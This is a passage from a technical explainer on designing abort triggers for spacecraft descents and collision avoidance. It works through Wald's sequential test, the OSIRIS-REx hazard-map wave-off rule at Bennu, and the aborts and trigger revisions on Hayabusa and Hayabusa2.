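| Reading | Likelihood ratio of this reading | Combined ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Take another reading |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.8 | Take another reading |
| 2.4 | 16 | 30 | Take another reading |
| 1.9 | 6.0 | 181 | Abort |

The second reading looks safe, which weakens the evidence for an abort but doesn't erase it. A rule that required three readings in a row above 1.0 would have restarted its count. For this sensor, Wald's test needs about three readings on average, while a test with a fixed number of readings would need six to achieve the same error rates.

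Carpenter and Markley apply the test to satellites on a possible collision course, where each round of tracking gives a new estimate of the probability of a collision. They convert Wald's bounds into two limits on that probability. The limits also depend on the probability before tracking began, which is 0.31 per cent in their space station example. The station manoeuvres if tracking raises the probability to 1 per cent, and the alarm is dismissed if it falls below 0.01 per cent. These limits correspond to targets of 29 per cent for false alarms and 2.4 per cent for missed collisions.

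In a million simulated encounters, the test missed 0.75 per cent of the collisions and raised false alarms in 26 per cent of the safe passes. Because collisions were so rare, about 99 per cent of the alarms were false.

Wald's test sets no deadline for a decision, so a spacecraft may have to act before the test reaches one. Eight hours before closest approach, 62,337 of the simulated encounters were still undecided, and 91 of those would have ended in a collision. Carpenter and Markley recommend a manoeuvre in such cases, which raised the false-alarm rate to 32 per cent. That choice makes sense if a collision is more than about 685 times as bad as a manoeuvre, a reasonable assumption for a crewed station.

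### A possible moon of Bennu

Before OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu, nobody could rule out a small moon that might cross the spacecraft's path. Mashiku and Carpenter (2016), in *A Collision Avoidance Strategy for a Potential Natural Satellite*, proposed using Wald's test to decide when the spacecraft should move out of the way. They simulated 500 encounters with a moon 1.5 metres across. The spacecraft tracked the moon for four hours, which left eight hours before closest approach.

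| Target for each error | False alarms in 481 safe passes | Missed collisions out of 19 | Undecided out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 217 | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 66 | 2 | 137 |

Stricter targets cut false alarms by more than two-thirds but left over a quarter of the encounters undecided. When only three hours remained after tracking, the stricter test left 173 encounters undecided. Mashiku and Carpenter suggest adjusting the targets to the time and fuel available in each phase of the mission.

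Neither setting met its targets reliably. With a target of 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate was 13.7 per cent, although Wald's inequalities should have limited it to about 1.01 per cent. That limit holds only if the probabilities are accurate, so the gap suggests the simulation's estimates of collision risk were inaccurate. Mashiku and Carpenter present the work as a preliminary study, and the method would need better estimates before it could control a real spacecraft.

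The test also assumes that the answer stays the same while the evidence accumulates. This holds for two objects on predictable orbits, which will either collide or not. But the ground below a probe drifting over an asteroid may be safe in one reading and dangerous in the next. Multiplying all the readings together would let old evidence of safe ground outweigh new evidence of a rock. Designers of a landing trigger would have to restart the test for each patch of ground or use a method made for changing conditions.

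### When a sensor goes silent

Missing data need their own rule, because a system can treat them as a sign of danger, a sign of safety or a reason to wait. Hayabusa's designers treated them as a sign of danger and made the loss of laser or camera data a reason to return.

If designers don't decide how to treat a missing reading, the electronics may determine this by accident. In Melcher and colleagues' example, a sensor with no output counts as reading zero. That zero counts as evidence for an abort if the trigger fires on low pressure, but against one if the trigger fires when a reading is too high. The software should record a missing value as missing so that it can apply the intended rule.

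Engineers can use the likelihood ratio to choose that rule. Suppose a sensor drops out in 2 per cent of safe descents and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, perhaps because dust or rough ground scatters its beam. A dropout is then five times as likely when there is a hazard, so it raises a 1 per cent risk to 4.8 per cent. If dropouts are equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and a dropout doesn't change the estimated risk.

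Even then, the craft has lost its protection. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of descents meet a hazard and the trigger catches 95 per cent of those hazards, so losing the trigger raises the risk of a missed hazard from 0.05 to 1 per cent. If aborts are safe, a craft that has permanently lost its only sensor should abort when losing the craft would be more than 100 times as bad as aborting.

When sensor readings drop out briefly, waiting is often better than aborting. A healthy craft can lose readings for a while, as Hayabusa2 did with its altimeter, and its software can estimate the missing values from the last good reading and the known motion. That estimate becomes less accurate with time, and the wait has to end while the craft can still complete an abort. A trigger therefore needs a maximum gap for each phase of the descent and a default action if the gap exceeds it.

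When several sensors vote on whether to abort, engineers also have to decide how a missing reading affects the vote. If each sensor detects a hazard 90 per cent of the time, a rule that needs votes from three of the four sensors misses about 5 per cent of hazards. If one sensor drops out and the rule still needs three votes, it misses 27 per cent. Requiring only two votes from the remaining three sensors reduces this to 2.8 per cent, but raises the chance of a false alarm from one in a billion to three in a million.

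If all four pressure sensors drop out, no vote is possible. Melcher and colleagues say that qualification removes the risk from such a failure. Rejecting all four sensors prevents a false abort, but if the pressure really is low, the rocket is still in danger, and the crew will get a warning only if the rule treats the loss of every sensor as a reason to abort.

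## Turn a terrain map into an abort rule: OSIRIS-REx

The OSIRIS-REx team wrote its main abort rule after the spacecraft had reached Bennu, because the ground was much rougher than the engineers had planned for. Telescope measurements before launch had shown that Bennu's surface warmed and cooled at a rate that matched fine-grained ground on Earth. The team therefore expected large areas like beaches (Burns and Lauretta, 2025, *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*). Engineers designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. When it arrived in late 2018, its cameras showed boulders almost everywhere and no clear area of that size.

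The mission's papers differ on how much safe ground there was. Burns and Lauretta give the largest hazard-free areas a radius of 4 metres. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, 2020) gives a radius of no more than 8 metres. For Nightingale, the site the team chose, NASA's *X Marks the Spot* (2019) gives a safe area about 16 metres across, which fits the 8-metre radius. *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis* (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025) describes the same site as about 8 metres across, which fits the 4-metre radius.

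Someone may have confused a radius with a diameter. The safe area may also have shrunk during mapping, since Berry and colleagues still had to add rocks that could endanger the sampling head. A radius of 8 metres gives a tenth of the area the designers had counted on, and a radius of 4 metres gives about a fortieth. With an accuracy of 25 metres, the craft could not have aimed safely at an area of either size.

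### Better aim, and a rule for when it failed

The original guidance used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar gave the craft's height but not its sideways position, and the readings jumped as the craft passed over large boulders. The team switched to Natural Feature Tracking, a camera-based system that engineers had added late in development because the lidar was behind schedule. The onboard computer could not run both, so the craft would descend without lidar.

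The team also replaced cautious pre-launch assumptions about thrusters and navigation with measurements from flight. Together, these changes cut the expected three-standard-deviation landing error from 17–20 metres to 6–8 metres. Nightingale had the largest error of the four final candidate sites, at 8.1 metres.

That was still not good enough for a simple abort rule. The craft already had one, which ended the descent if the predicted contact point was too far from the centre of the site, but engineers had intended it for descents that had gone badly off course. If the errors at Nightingale were equal in every direction, a limit of 4 metres would have aborted about a third of all descents, including many headed for safe ground just outside the circle. A looser limit would have let the craft touch down beside a boulder.

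The engineers needed an abort rule that varied with the terrain. *OSIRIS-REx* (2017), the mission's pre-launch description, included plans for safety maps to help people choose a site. A software patch later put a hazard map on the spacecraft itself.

### From orbit to the last check

The table combines the schedule in NASA's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) with the heights that Berry and colleagues give.

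| Time before contact | Height | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 21 minutes | In orbit | Fire the thrusters to leave orbit |
| 2 hours 56 minutes | On the way down | Start taking images for feature tracking |
| 23 minutes | Just before Checkpoint | Predict position and speed, and adjust the next two burns |
| 22 minutes | 125 metres | Checkpoint burn: head down towards the surface |
| 11 minutes | 50 metres | Matchpoint burn: slow the descent and match the ground's rotation |
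| 9 minutes | Below 50 metres | Predict the contact point |
| Under 1 minute | 5 metres | Check the hazard map, then continue or wave off |

If the Checkpoint burn had failed, the craft would have drifted past Bennu. After the Matchpoint burn it fell freely and could no longer correct its aim, so the only choice left was whether to continue. Falling the last 5 metres at 10 centimetres per second would take about 50 seconds, but a radio signal took more than a quarter of an hour to reach Earth, so the software had to decide.

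It worked in five steps:

1. It used a terrain model to draw each stored surface feature as the camera should see it from the craft's estimated position. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*, describe how the team built this catalogue of features.
2. It searched the latest image for the best match to each drawing. A match had to reach a minimum score, which is a form of sensor data qualification.
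3. It used any shift between the expected and actual places to correct its estimate of position and velocity. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with new measurements, weighted each by its uncertainty.
4. It projected the path down to the surface, which gave a predicted contact point and an uncertainty around it.
5. At 5 metres, it calculated the probability that the craft would touch a hazardous place. If this was above the threshold, it fired the thrusters to back away.

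The filter reduces the need for a separate persistence rule. It combines many images, so one slightly wrong match normally moves the estimate only a little. But a mistake in the terrain model could affect many matches at once, just as a common-cause failure can affect several ordinary sensors.

### What counted as a hazard

A boulder could be dangerous even if the sampling head missed it. The head sat at the end of an arm more than 2 metres long, and simulations of contact with different kinds of ground showed that the craft might tip by as much as 25 degrees before it backed away. A craft tipping towards a tall boulder could hit it during contact or on the way up. The team therefore marked every place where touching the surface and then tipping 25 degrees could cause a collision. The maps recorded boulder heights and crater depths, according to NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking*.

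The maps had four colours:

| Colour | Is contact there hazardous? | Would the craft abort if it predicted contact there? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Possibly | Yes |
| Yellow | No, but a red area is close | Yes |
| Green | No | No |
| Pink | Yes, but the hazard is very small | No |

The yellow areas are deliberate false alarms, and their width depends on how accurately the craft can predict where it will land. To compare sites, Berry and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 1.27 metres at three standard deviations, or about 42 centimetres at one. Suppose a hazard has a long, straight edge and the error is equal in every direction. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the craft would abort if it predicted contact within 70 centimetres of that edge. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the margin would be about a metre. At either threshold, halving the uncertainty would halve the margin and prevent some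 false alarms.

The pink areas are hazards that would not trigger an abort under the rule. With the same uncertainty and a threshold of 5 per cent, an isolated hazardous patch 25 centimetres across would never cause an abort, even with the predicted contact point at its centre, because the craft would probably miss such a small patch.

### How 0.5 per cent becomes 200 to 1

Burns and Lauretta say the maps use a 0.5 per cent threshold for the likelihood of damage to the spacecraft. If that threshold applies to each descent, and if the damage destroys the craft and a wave-off is perfectly safe, then the cost formula makes losing the craft 1/0.005, or 200, times as bad as an abort.

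Berry and colleagues instead define the 0.5 per cent as the total probability of unsafe contact over all the places where the craft might come down. They chose it to leave a margin below the mission's requirement of 1 per cent, then worked back to a threshold for each site. They do not give those thresholds, but each must be above 0.5 per cent, because the total is an average over many possible descents, most of them over clear ground, and no descent that continues can have a risk above the threshold.

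The difference can be large. Suppose 90 per cent of descents head for clear ground and carry no risk, while the risks of the rest are spread evenly between zero and the threshold. An overall risk of 0.5 per cent then requires a threshold of 10 per cent. If every unsafe contact destroyed the craft, using that threshold would be equivalent to counting the loss of the craft as only 10 times as bad as an abort.

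Other assumptions raise the ratio again. The craft might touch a marked place but tip the other way and survive. If one unsafe contact in five destroyed the craft, a 10 per cent threshold would mean a 2 per cent risk of loss, and the ratio would be 50. If one wave-off in 200 also destroyed the craft, the ratio would be about 67. So 200 to 1 is correct only if a single descent aborts at a 0.5 per cent risk of loss. Berry and colleagues start from a safety requirement and do not compare the cost of a loss with the cost of an abort.

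Their method is the Neyman–Pearson approach turned round: the OSIRIS-REx engineers fixed the rate of unsafe contact instead of the false-alarm rate, and then compared how often each site would cause an abort. They defined the probability of success as:

*probability of success = 1 − probability of wave-off − probability of unsafe contact*

This formula gives a wave-off and an unsafe contact the same weight, which would be a strange way to set a threshold. It works for ranking sites because the unsafe-contact total was 0.5 per cent at all of them, so the ranking depends only on wave-offs.

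### Nightingale or Osprey

By late 2019 the team had narrowed fifty candidate sites to two, Nightingale and Osprey. Nightingale had more fine-grained material, especially near the centre, where the craft was most likely to touch, but its predicted chance of an abort was just under 8 per cent, about ten times Osprey's. The mission required at least an 80 per cent chance of collecting 60 grams on each attempt, according to *Assessing the Sampleability of Bennu's Surface* (Walsh, Bierhaus and colleagues, 2022).

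The Mission Planning Board, a group of senior team members and partners, was split. The majority preferred Nightingale because a touch there was more likely to collect enough. They also worried about having to judge whether a sample from Osprey was large enough. Mesh would hide part of the sample from the cameras. The team planned to weigh it by spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended, a method nobody had tried with a real sample. The expected error was ±45 grams at three standard deviations, so the team wanted a measurement above 80 grams to be 90 per cent confident of having at least 60. A sample of 70 grams would be enough, but it would pass that test only about one time in four.

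The minority preferred Osprey because they thought any attempt that reached the surface would probably collect enough material, whatever the sampling estimates suggested. Those estimates rested on assumptions about Bennu's surface material that nobody could confirm from orbit, but the spacecraft was clearly more likely to reach the surface at Osprey.

The underlying disagreement was about how likely a touch at Osprey was to collect enough material. With abort probabilities of 8 per cent at Nightingale and 0.8 per cent at Osprey, and counting only the first attempt, Nightingale is the better choice if a touch there is at least 1.08 times as likely to collect enough as one at Osprey. If Osprey's chance was 80 per cent, Nightingale needed about 86. If Osprey's chance was above 93 per cent, even certain collection from a touch at Nightingale would not have made up for its extra aborts.

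The calculation changes if an abort at one site leads to an attempt at the other. The craft then fails to touch Bennu only if both attempts abort. The probability of that is 0.08 × 0.008, or about 1 in 1,600, whichever site comes first, so even a small advantage in sampling favours trying Nightingale first. This supports the majority, as long as wave-offs are safe and the mission has time and fuel for a second attempt.

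The team expected to make its next attempt at the backup site, Osprey, after either a wave-off at 5 metres or a touch that collected too little. In Bennu's weak gravity, thruster exhaust from a wave-off could blow away or rearrange the material at Nightingale. A touch would also disturb the features the software needed for navigation. A wave-off would at least have saved the nitrogen gas, which blows material into the sampling head a second after contact. The craft carried three bottles, enough for three attempts.

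Burns and Lauretta both chose Nightingale, and NASA's head of science agreed. A false alarm there would have meant losing the site with the best prospects, as well as fuel and time.

### The go/no-go points and two rehearsals

The site choice was the first of four go/no-go decisions the team had defined before launch. The second covered the rehearsals and the sampling descent, the third covered storing the sample, and the fourth covered releasing the capsule at Earth. Burns was responsible for the spacecraft's safety and Lauretta for the science, but NASA headquarters also had to approve each decision.

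In the original plan, NASA would give the second approval before the first rehearsal. The team would set performance limits for each rehearsal in advance, and if the craft stayed within them, the approval would remain valid through the sampling descent. After the switch to feature tracking, nobody had enough flight experience to set those limits well, so the team moved the approval to after the first rehearsal. Independent navigation experts reviewed the new system beforehand.

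On 14 April 2020 the craft left orbit, made the Checkpoint burn, descended to roughly 60 metres and backed away. The team tested whether the software could recognise the stored features, converge on a good estimate of the craft's position and correct the burn in the right direction. It did all three, and predicted a contact point 2.6 metres from the target.

The team then considered skipping the second rehearsal. The pandemic had delayed a restart of the onboard computer because it needed staff on site, and the June restart required the spacecraft to leave orbit and return over four weeks. The team could either attempt to sample in August or rehearse in August and sample in October, according to Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*.

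Those who wanted to go straight to sampling argued that the first rehearsal had gone well and that the second would take the craft to about 40 metres anyway, so it might as well carry on, with the automatic abort for protection. But an abort at 5 metres could spoil the Nightingale site. The other side argued that a second rehearsal would provide more data before the team took that risk, although it would cause a long delay and be somewhat risky itself.

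The project's leaders chose to rehearse. In the second rehearsal, on 11 August, the craft also completed the Matchpoint burn, and everything stayed within the expected limits. Neither rehearsal went low enough to reach the hazard check at 5 metres.

### 20 October 2020

During the sampling descent, at an altitude of 5 metres, the software calculated a 0 per cent probability of unsafe contact, and the spacecraft continued. It touched Bennu within 1 metre of the target. Norman and colleagues report that it made contact 3.5 centimetres from the point the software had predicted and within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time.

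The ground gave way more than the team expected, and the sampling head sank almost half a metre. It collected so much material that a rock wedged its flap open and some began to escape. The team cancelled the weighing and stored the sample early. In September 2023 the capsule brought 121.6 grams to Earth, more than twice the requirement. That supports the majority's view that Nightingale had plenty of material, but nobody knows whether Osprey would have provided enough.

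The flight did not test the choice of abort threshold, because the estimated risk was 0 per cent and the craft would have continued with a threshold of 0.1, 0.5 or 10 per cent. A single descent is also weak evidence of how often the rule would abort. Even if the true chance of an abort at Nightingale had been 50 per cent instead of 8, the craft would have had an even chance of descending without one.

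The result is better evidence about the navigation. If the uncertainty in the landing prediction had been the 1.27 metres assumed for choosing sites, an error of 3.5 centimetres or less would have occurred only about once in 300 descents. Berry and colleagues had called the 1.27-metre figure conservative and expected to improve it for the chosen site. One descent cannot establish the true uncertainty, but it suggests that the yellow margins on the site-selection maps were wider than necessary. An engineer could use narrower margins on a later flight to reduce false alarms without changing the threshold.

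### Plans for Apophis

After releasing its capsule, the spacecraft was renamed OSIRIS-APEX and set off for another asteroid, Apophis, where it is due to arrive in 2029. Moreau and colleagues plan to use feature tracking for routine navigation, so the spacecraft can point its instruments without waiting for new position estimates from Earth. At Bennu, the system ran for only a few hours at a time and mainly controlled the descent. At Apophis, it would send information to the attitude control system, which would make it harder for people to check the safety of each activity in advance. The team is therefore considering changes to the onboard fault protection.

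The team also decided to drop an automatic abort. OSIRIS-REx had been programmed to fire its thrusters and drift away towards the Sun whenever it entered safe mode. A spacecraft entering safe mode fires its thrusters briefly to stop itself from turning. Near Bennu, this could have changed its speed by 1 or 2 centimetres per second, enough in the worst case to make it hit the asteroid within 12 hours. Controllers might have needed a day or more to find out whether it was on a dangerous path.

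The chance of a dangerous safe-mode entry was below 1 per cent over the whole stay at Bennu, so most of these departures would have been false alarms. Planners still had to prepare a way back to the asteroid for every phase of the mission. At Apophis, where the budget is about two-thirds of what it was at Bennu, the craft will enter safe mode without the escape burn. Moreau and colleagues consider the added risk negligible and are willing to accept more risk on an extended mission. The sample is already on Earth, so losing the craft would matter less now than at Bennu.

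## Revise the triggers after an abort: Hayabusa and Hayabusa2

OSIRIS-REx's hazard check found no danger on the only descent that reached it, so the team never had to revise its rule after a wave-off. The Japanese teams had more practice, because two of Hayabusa's descents and two of Hayabusa2's involved an abort. Each time, engineers had days or weeks to decide what to change before the next descent.

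Hayabusa went down towards Itokawa five times in November 2005. Dates in the table are Japanese.

| Date | Lowest point | How the descent ended | What the team changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | About 700 metres | Abort command from Earth | Added a ground tool to correct the probe's drift |
| 9 November | 70 metres | As planned (test) | Gave up one of two candidate landing sites |
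| 12 November | About 55 metres | As planned (rehearsal) | Reset the gain of the short-range laser finder |
| 20 November | Surface | Obstacle alarm, blocked climb, landing without sampling | Stopped the obstacle sensors from causing an abort |
| 26 November | Surface | Touchdown and automatic climb | None: no further descent |

### Repairs before the first landing

The descent of 4 November was a rehearsal to calibrate the short-range laser finder and drop a small hopping robot, according to JAXA's *Hayabusa's Practice Descent (Rehearsal) on November 4th* (2005). Controllers aborted it because of bad data, which the project manager, Kawaguchi, later explained in *「はやぶさ」探査機とそのミッション* (2006), a Japanese-language account of the whole mission. The image-processing software had picked out several objects in the camera's view, so the computer could no longer set the direction of descent correctly.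 The laser altimeter's beam had also missed the asteroid.

In response, the team repaired the navigation and tested the repair on a descent with no planned landing. On 9 November the probe approached twice, to 70 and 500 metres. The image processing worked both times, and the camera correctly tracked a target marker, a reflective ball dropped as a landmark. Controllers also tried a new tool for correcting sideways drift. They needed it because the thrusters used in place of the failed reaction wheels also pushed the probe slightly off course.

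The rehearsal on 12 November showed that Itokawa's surface reflected considerably more light than the designers had assumed, so the team adjusted the laser finder's automatic gain. The obstacle sensors also worked by reflected light, so a brighter surface would have made them more likely to raise a false alarm. Kawaguchi does not make that connection, but it fits what happened eight days later.

### 20 November: a trigger and an inhibit in conflict

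On 20 November the obstacle alarm called for a climb, but the tilt limit blocked it. According to Kawaguchi, the software then cancelled the climb, held the orientation it had kept while hovering, and waited for new commands from Earth.

Waiting is a reasonable fallback for a craft that can hover, but Hayabusa was already falling, and controllers on Earth could not respond in time. It bounced at 6:10 and 6:30, then sat on the surface for about 30 minutes. It took all the risk of a landing with no chance of firing a projectile to collect a sample, because the software had broken off the sampling sequence and never activated the sensor that was supposed to detect touchdown and trigger the firing.

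Controllers wrongly concluded that the probe was drifting about 10 metres up, when it was on the ground. Matogawa, who was in the control room, reported the next day that the radio signal seemed to show it still descending at 2 centimetres per second, half an hour after it should have left. Kawaguchi ordered a climb because he feared that heat from the ground would damage the electronics. He also ordered the probe into safe mode because NASA's Goldstone antenna was about to lose contact with it. Both orders would have been right if he had known that the probe was on the ground.

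JAXA gives 6:58 as the time of the emergency take-off command that began the climb, and Kawaguchi gives 7:14. A signal took about 16 minutes to reach the probe, so 6:58 is probably when controllers sent the command and 7:14 when it arrived. By either time, more than an hour had passed since the fall began.

Both rules made sense separately. A probe that detects an obstacle should leave, and a badly tilted probe should not fire its engines, because the thrust could push it sideways or into the ground. The trouble came from a combination of the two:

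| Obstacle alarm | Tilt within the limit for a climb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Continue, and sample on contact |
| Yes | Yes | Climb away |
| Yes | No | Cancel the climb, wait for Earth, and land with the sampler off |

To catch the conflict between the obstacle alarm and the tilt limit, engineers would have had to list, for each trigger, every inhibit that could block its response, and name a fallback for each case. Testing the alarm and the limit separately would have shown nothing wrong.

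Several fallbacks would have been better than waiting. The tilt limit could have delayed the climb instead of cancelling it. The fall took half an hour, so if the alarm came early, the thrusters had time to straighten the probe before trying again. If a climb was impossible, the software could have switched the sampler back on, since contact was now unavoidable. A timer could also have started a climb once the laser range finder had read almost zero for a minute or two. Instead, the thrusters fired short pulses to correct the probe's orientation, which were too weak to lift it off the ground.

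Recovering from the failed landing also took up most of the team's time before its next attempt. The probe was tens of kilometres from Itokawa when controllers regained proper contact, and they needed all of 21 and 22 November to bring it out of safe mode.

### 26 November: three safeguards and a disabled alarm

For the second attempt, the team cut the list of events that could stop the descent. Matogawa gives the three safeguards that remained:

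1. The laser altimeter loses sight of Itokawa.
2. Two of the short-range laser finder's four beams stop working.
3. The probe's tilt relative to the ground exceeds 60 degrees.

The obstacle sensors stayed on, but an alarm could no longer cause an abort. Matogawa explains that the sensors had reported obstacles even at their lowest detection range, so the team had no lower setting to try.

The team also simplified the descent by cancelling its plan to drop a second target marker. It worried that the camera would confuse the new marker with the one already on the ground, so the probe ran through the release sequence without releasing anything and steered by the old marker.

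The remaining safeguards were still needed. When the laser range finder gave a height of 22 metres, its four beams measured distances from 17 to 35 metres, and people in the control room remarked on how steep the ground looked. The tilt stayed within 60 degrees. After the probe turned to match the slope, the obstacle sensors raised another alarm, but the descent continued. At 7:07 the probe touched the ground at about 10 centimetres per second, and the software commanded two shots and an immediate climb.

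Switching off the obstacle alarm removed the most likely cause of a conflict like the one on 20 November. But if the tilt limit for a powered climb was still in force, a laser beam failing at the wrong moment could have left the probe waiting for commands from Earth again.

### A success signal without a shot

At 7:35 a monitor showed "WCT" in green, which meant that the computer had issued the commands for the sampling sequence. People in the room celebrated, but Kawaguchi said they weren't sure yet, because they still had to confirm that the explosive charges had gone off. That day JAXA (2005) published the headline "Hayabusa is sure to have succeeded in asteroid sampling!"

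Less than two weeks later, JAXA had the record from the device that controlled the charges, but could not find data showing a successful discharge. JAXA's *Status of the Hayabusa* (2005) reported a high chance that no projectile had fired on 26 November. Spaceflight Now reported that the record held a "no fire" indication. JAXA left open the possibility that a later loss of power had reset the equipment and affected the record. It gave no cause for a failure to fire, and its account doesn't show whether any of the changes to the safeguards contributed.

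So "WCT" confirmed a command, but people took it to mean that the shots had been fired. Hayabusa2's team used better evidence. After the first touchdown, they checked that the projector's temperature had risen, which happens only if the charge burns.

Hayabusa's capsule brought back microscopic grains from Itokawa in June 2010. Contact alone can stir up dust, so the grains don't show whether a projectile fired.

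### Whether the team was right to disable the alarm

An alarm justifies an abort only if it is much more common over dangerous ground than over safe ground. Suppose the obstacle sensors fired on 99 per cent of dangerous descents but also on 90 per cent of safe ones. An alarm would then raise a 10 per cent risk to just under 11 per cent, which is too small an increase to justify aborting. The same sensors would also have fired on most later attempts, so a team that aborted at every alarm could have used up all its descents without landing.

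The team had few descents left, because this was already the second of the two scheduled attempts. Matogawa writes that the team would cancel the "next sampling" if the data confirmed the shots, so a further attempt was possible but not guaranteed.

Hayabusa would have had some value even if it had returned empty. Kawaguchi lists five technologies that the mission was meant to prove, including the return of a capsule straight from interplanetary flight, and an empty capsule could still have tested its heat shield and parachute. The several-attempts model treats an empty probe as worthless, so its rule that a craft with no sample aboard should never abort its last attempt is too strong for Hayabusa. Suppose an empty return was worth 30 per cent of full success, and a safe touchdown had an 80 per cent chance of collecting a sample. On the last attempt, continuing would then have been better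 unless the risk of losing the probe was above about 65 per cent, so the team could have badly misjudged the danger and still been right to continue.

The argument against the decision is that nothing else on board, including the three remaining safeguards, could detect a rock under a solar panel. The panels hung only about 2 metres above the tip of the sampling horn, and the body of the probe about 1 metre. The team was relying instead on its choice of site. After seeing close-up images, it had rejected the other candidate, the Woomera Desert, and kept the smoother MUSES Sea, where the probe had already bounced twice without serious damage.

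Instead of disabling the alarm, the team might have been able to make the software ignore a single reflection but abort if an alarm persisted or if the laser range finder also showed something sticking up. Either change would have needed testing, and the team had spent much of the six days between the landings recovering the probe. Disabling the alarm was sound given so little time and so few attempts, but it would have been much harder to justify if the team had had another month at Itokawa.

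The outcome only weakly supports the decision. Kawaguchi reports that the probe's orientation stayed steady until the horn touched down, so no other part had hit the ground first, and the second alarm was almost certainly false. The probe survived both alarms across its two landings, but this rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance of loss above 78 per cent per alarm. This limit also assumes that the landings were independent, although they were close together on the same plain.

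A fuel leak hours after the second touchdown makes the outcome harder to interpret. The leak led to a long loss of contact, and JAXA postponed the return from 2007 to 2010. Matogawa says signs of thruster trouble had already appeared during the descent. Kawaguchi says the leak was on the top of the probe, away from the ground. If both describe the same fault, a rock that the sensors detected on 26 November is an unlikely cause. Damage from the half-hour on the hot surface six days earlier is harder to rule out.

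In a 2010 interview with IPMU News, Kawaguchi said that the mission had been full of risks and that its luck had surprised him.

### Hayabusa2's approach gates

Hayabusa2, which reached Ryugu in June 2018, gave people more chances to stop a descent than Hayabusa had. Its team set go/no-go points, called "gates", along the approach. The heights and steps below are mostly from the second touchdown.

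| Point | Height | Decision or check |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 20 kilometres | The team decides whether to start down |
| Gate 2 | 5 kilometres | The team decides whether to continue |
| Gate 3 | About 500 metres at the first touchdown | The team makes the final go/no-go decision |
| Gate 4 | Below Gate 3 | The team confirms the switch to the low-gain antenna |
| Onboard checkpoints | 30 metres and below | Software continues or aborts |
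| Gate 6 | After the climb | The team decides on the return to 20 kilometres |

At Gate 2, the probe needed approval to continue. Lakdawalla (2018) reports in *Hayabusa2 stops short of close approach on first touchdown rehearsal* that, on the first rehearsal, the probe paused below 5 kilometres and waited for approval. If the approval command had been lost, the probe would have kept waiting at a safe height.

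For the second touchdown, the team gave the final "go" 29 minutes before the probe reached an altitude of 30 metres. The signal took about 14 minutes to reach the probe. Below that altitude, the probe turned its main antenna away from Earth, and controllers could follow only the strength and frequency of its carrier signal.

Software then took over. *Hayabusa2 mission status* describes four checkpoints for the first touchdown. The probe had to lock on to the target marker, switch from the laser altimeter to the short-range laser finder, settle at 8.5 metres, and reach the right position and orientation for the final fall. If it failed any of these, it would fire its thrusters and climb away. According to *Hayabusa2*, the conditions were stored in a table that engineers could rewrite after arrival, so they could change the abort rules without replacing the flight software.

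The gates also let the team recover from a mistake. In February 2019 a wrong setting delayed the start of the first touchdown descent by five hours. The team sent the probe down faster instead of cancelling, and it rejoined the planned path at about 6.5 kilometres, well before the final decision.

However, a gate can only reveal faults that have appeared by the time the spacecraft reaches it. Both of Hayabusa2's aborts happened much lower and came from its laser altimeter.

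### Two aborts, one altimeter

The first rehearsal, on 12 September 2018, ended at about 600 metres, roughly 12 hours after the team had approved the descent at Gate 2. JAXA's *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1 (TD1-R1)* (2018) reported that the altimeter could no longer measure the distance to the surface, probably because Ryugu reflected so little light. Tsuda and colleagues later confirmed that the altimeter's settings did not suit such a dark surface. Sensor settings had to change after arrival at both asteroids, because Itokawa was brighter than expected and Ryugu was darker.

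The second abort came on 16 May 2019 at about 50 metres, during a descent to drop a target marker. JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (22 May 2019) traces it to a precaution against strong reflections. The probe's guidance was so accurate that the altimeter's beam might hit a reflective marker on the ground, which could upset the instrument. The software therefore lowered the altimeter's sensitivity as the probe passed 50 metres, the first time it had done so this close to the surface. Noise got into the data during the change, and the altimeter reported a height far too great. The software treated this as a minor fault and began what JAXA calls a "normal abort".

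| | 12 September 2018 | 16 May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Height** | About 600 metres | About 50 metres |
| **Trigger** | No altimeter reading | Implausibly high altimeter reading |
| **Cause** | Settings unsuited to a dark surface | Noise while the sensitivity was changing |
| **Change** | New settings, and more rehearsals | A way of changing the sensitivity without the noise |
| **Delay** | 33 days until a repeat rehearsal | 14 days until a repeat marker drop |

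The two aborts were only partly false alarms. Neither was a response to a hazard on the ground, but a probe that does not know its height is in danger even over flat ground. On 16 May, software that relied on the reading would have placed the probe higher than it was, which is more dangerous than placing it too low.

Waiting might have saved the May descent, because the probe was still more than eight minutes from contact. Its software could have rejected the sudden jump in height and continued on its last good estimate for ten seconds. If the noise had cleared by then, the marker drop could have gone ahead; otherwise, the probe would still have had 49 metres in which to abort.

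JAXA said the May abort would not delay its plans. The probe had photographed the area near its artificial crater on the way up, as the team had programmed it to do after any abort, and those images helped the team choose a landing point. JAXA had also planned two or three low descents for May and June, so the retry used a slot already in the schedule. But the abort left less time to land before Ryugu got too close to the Sun. JAXA expected to be able to land until the end of July, but Davis (2019) warned in *Hayabusa2 Encounters Snag Trying to Drop Second Target Marker* that the surface could be too hot as early as the start of July.

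The effects of the September abort are harder to isolate. The probe released two small rovers from 55 metres nine days later, so the altimeter was soon working again. But the abort left the team without data on how the probe's short-range laser finder behaved near the ground, which was one reason the team added two rehearsals in October. The first touchdown came four months later than planned. Most of that delay probably came from Ryugu's boulders, which forced the team to redesign the landing. Because of the delay, the team dropped the next planned touchdown and went straight to making the crater.

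Of the 16 descents from the end of July 2018 to the second touchdown, only these two ended in an abort. The probe made nine descents between them and three after the second, and neither fault recurred after its repair.

### A second touchdown with a sample aboard

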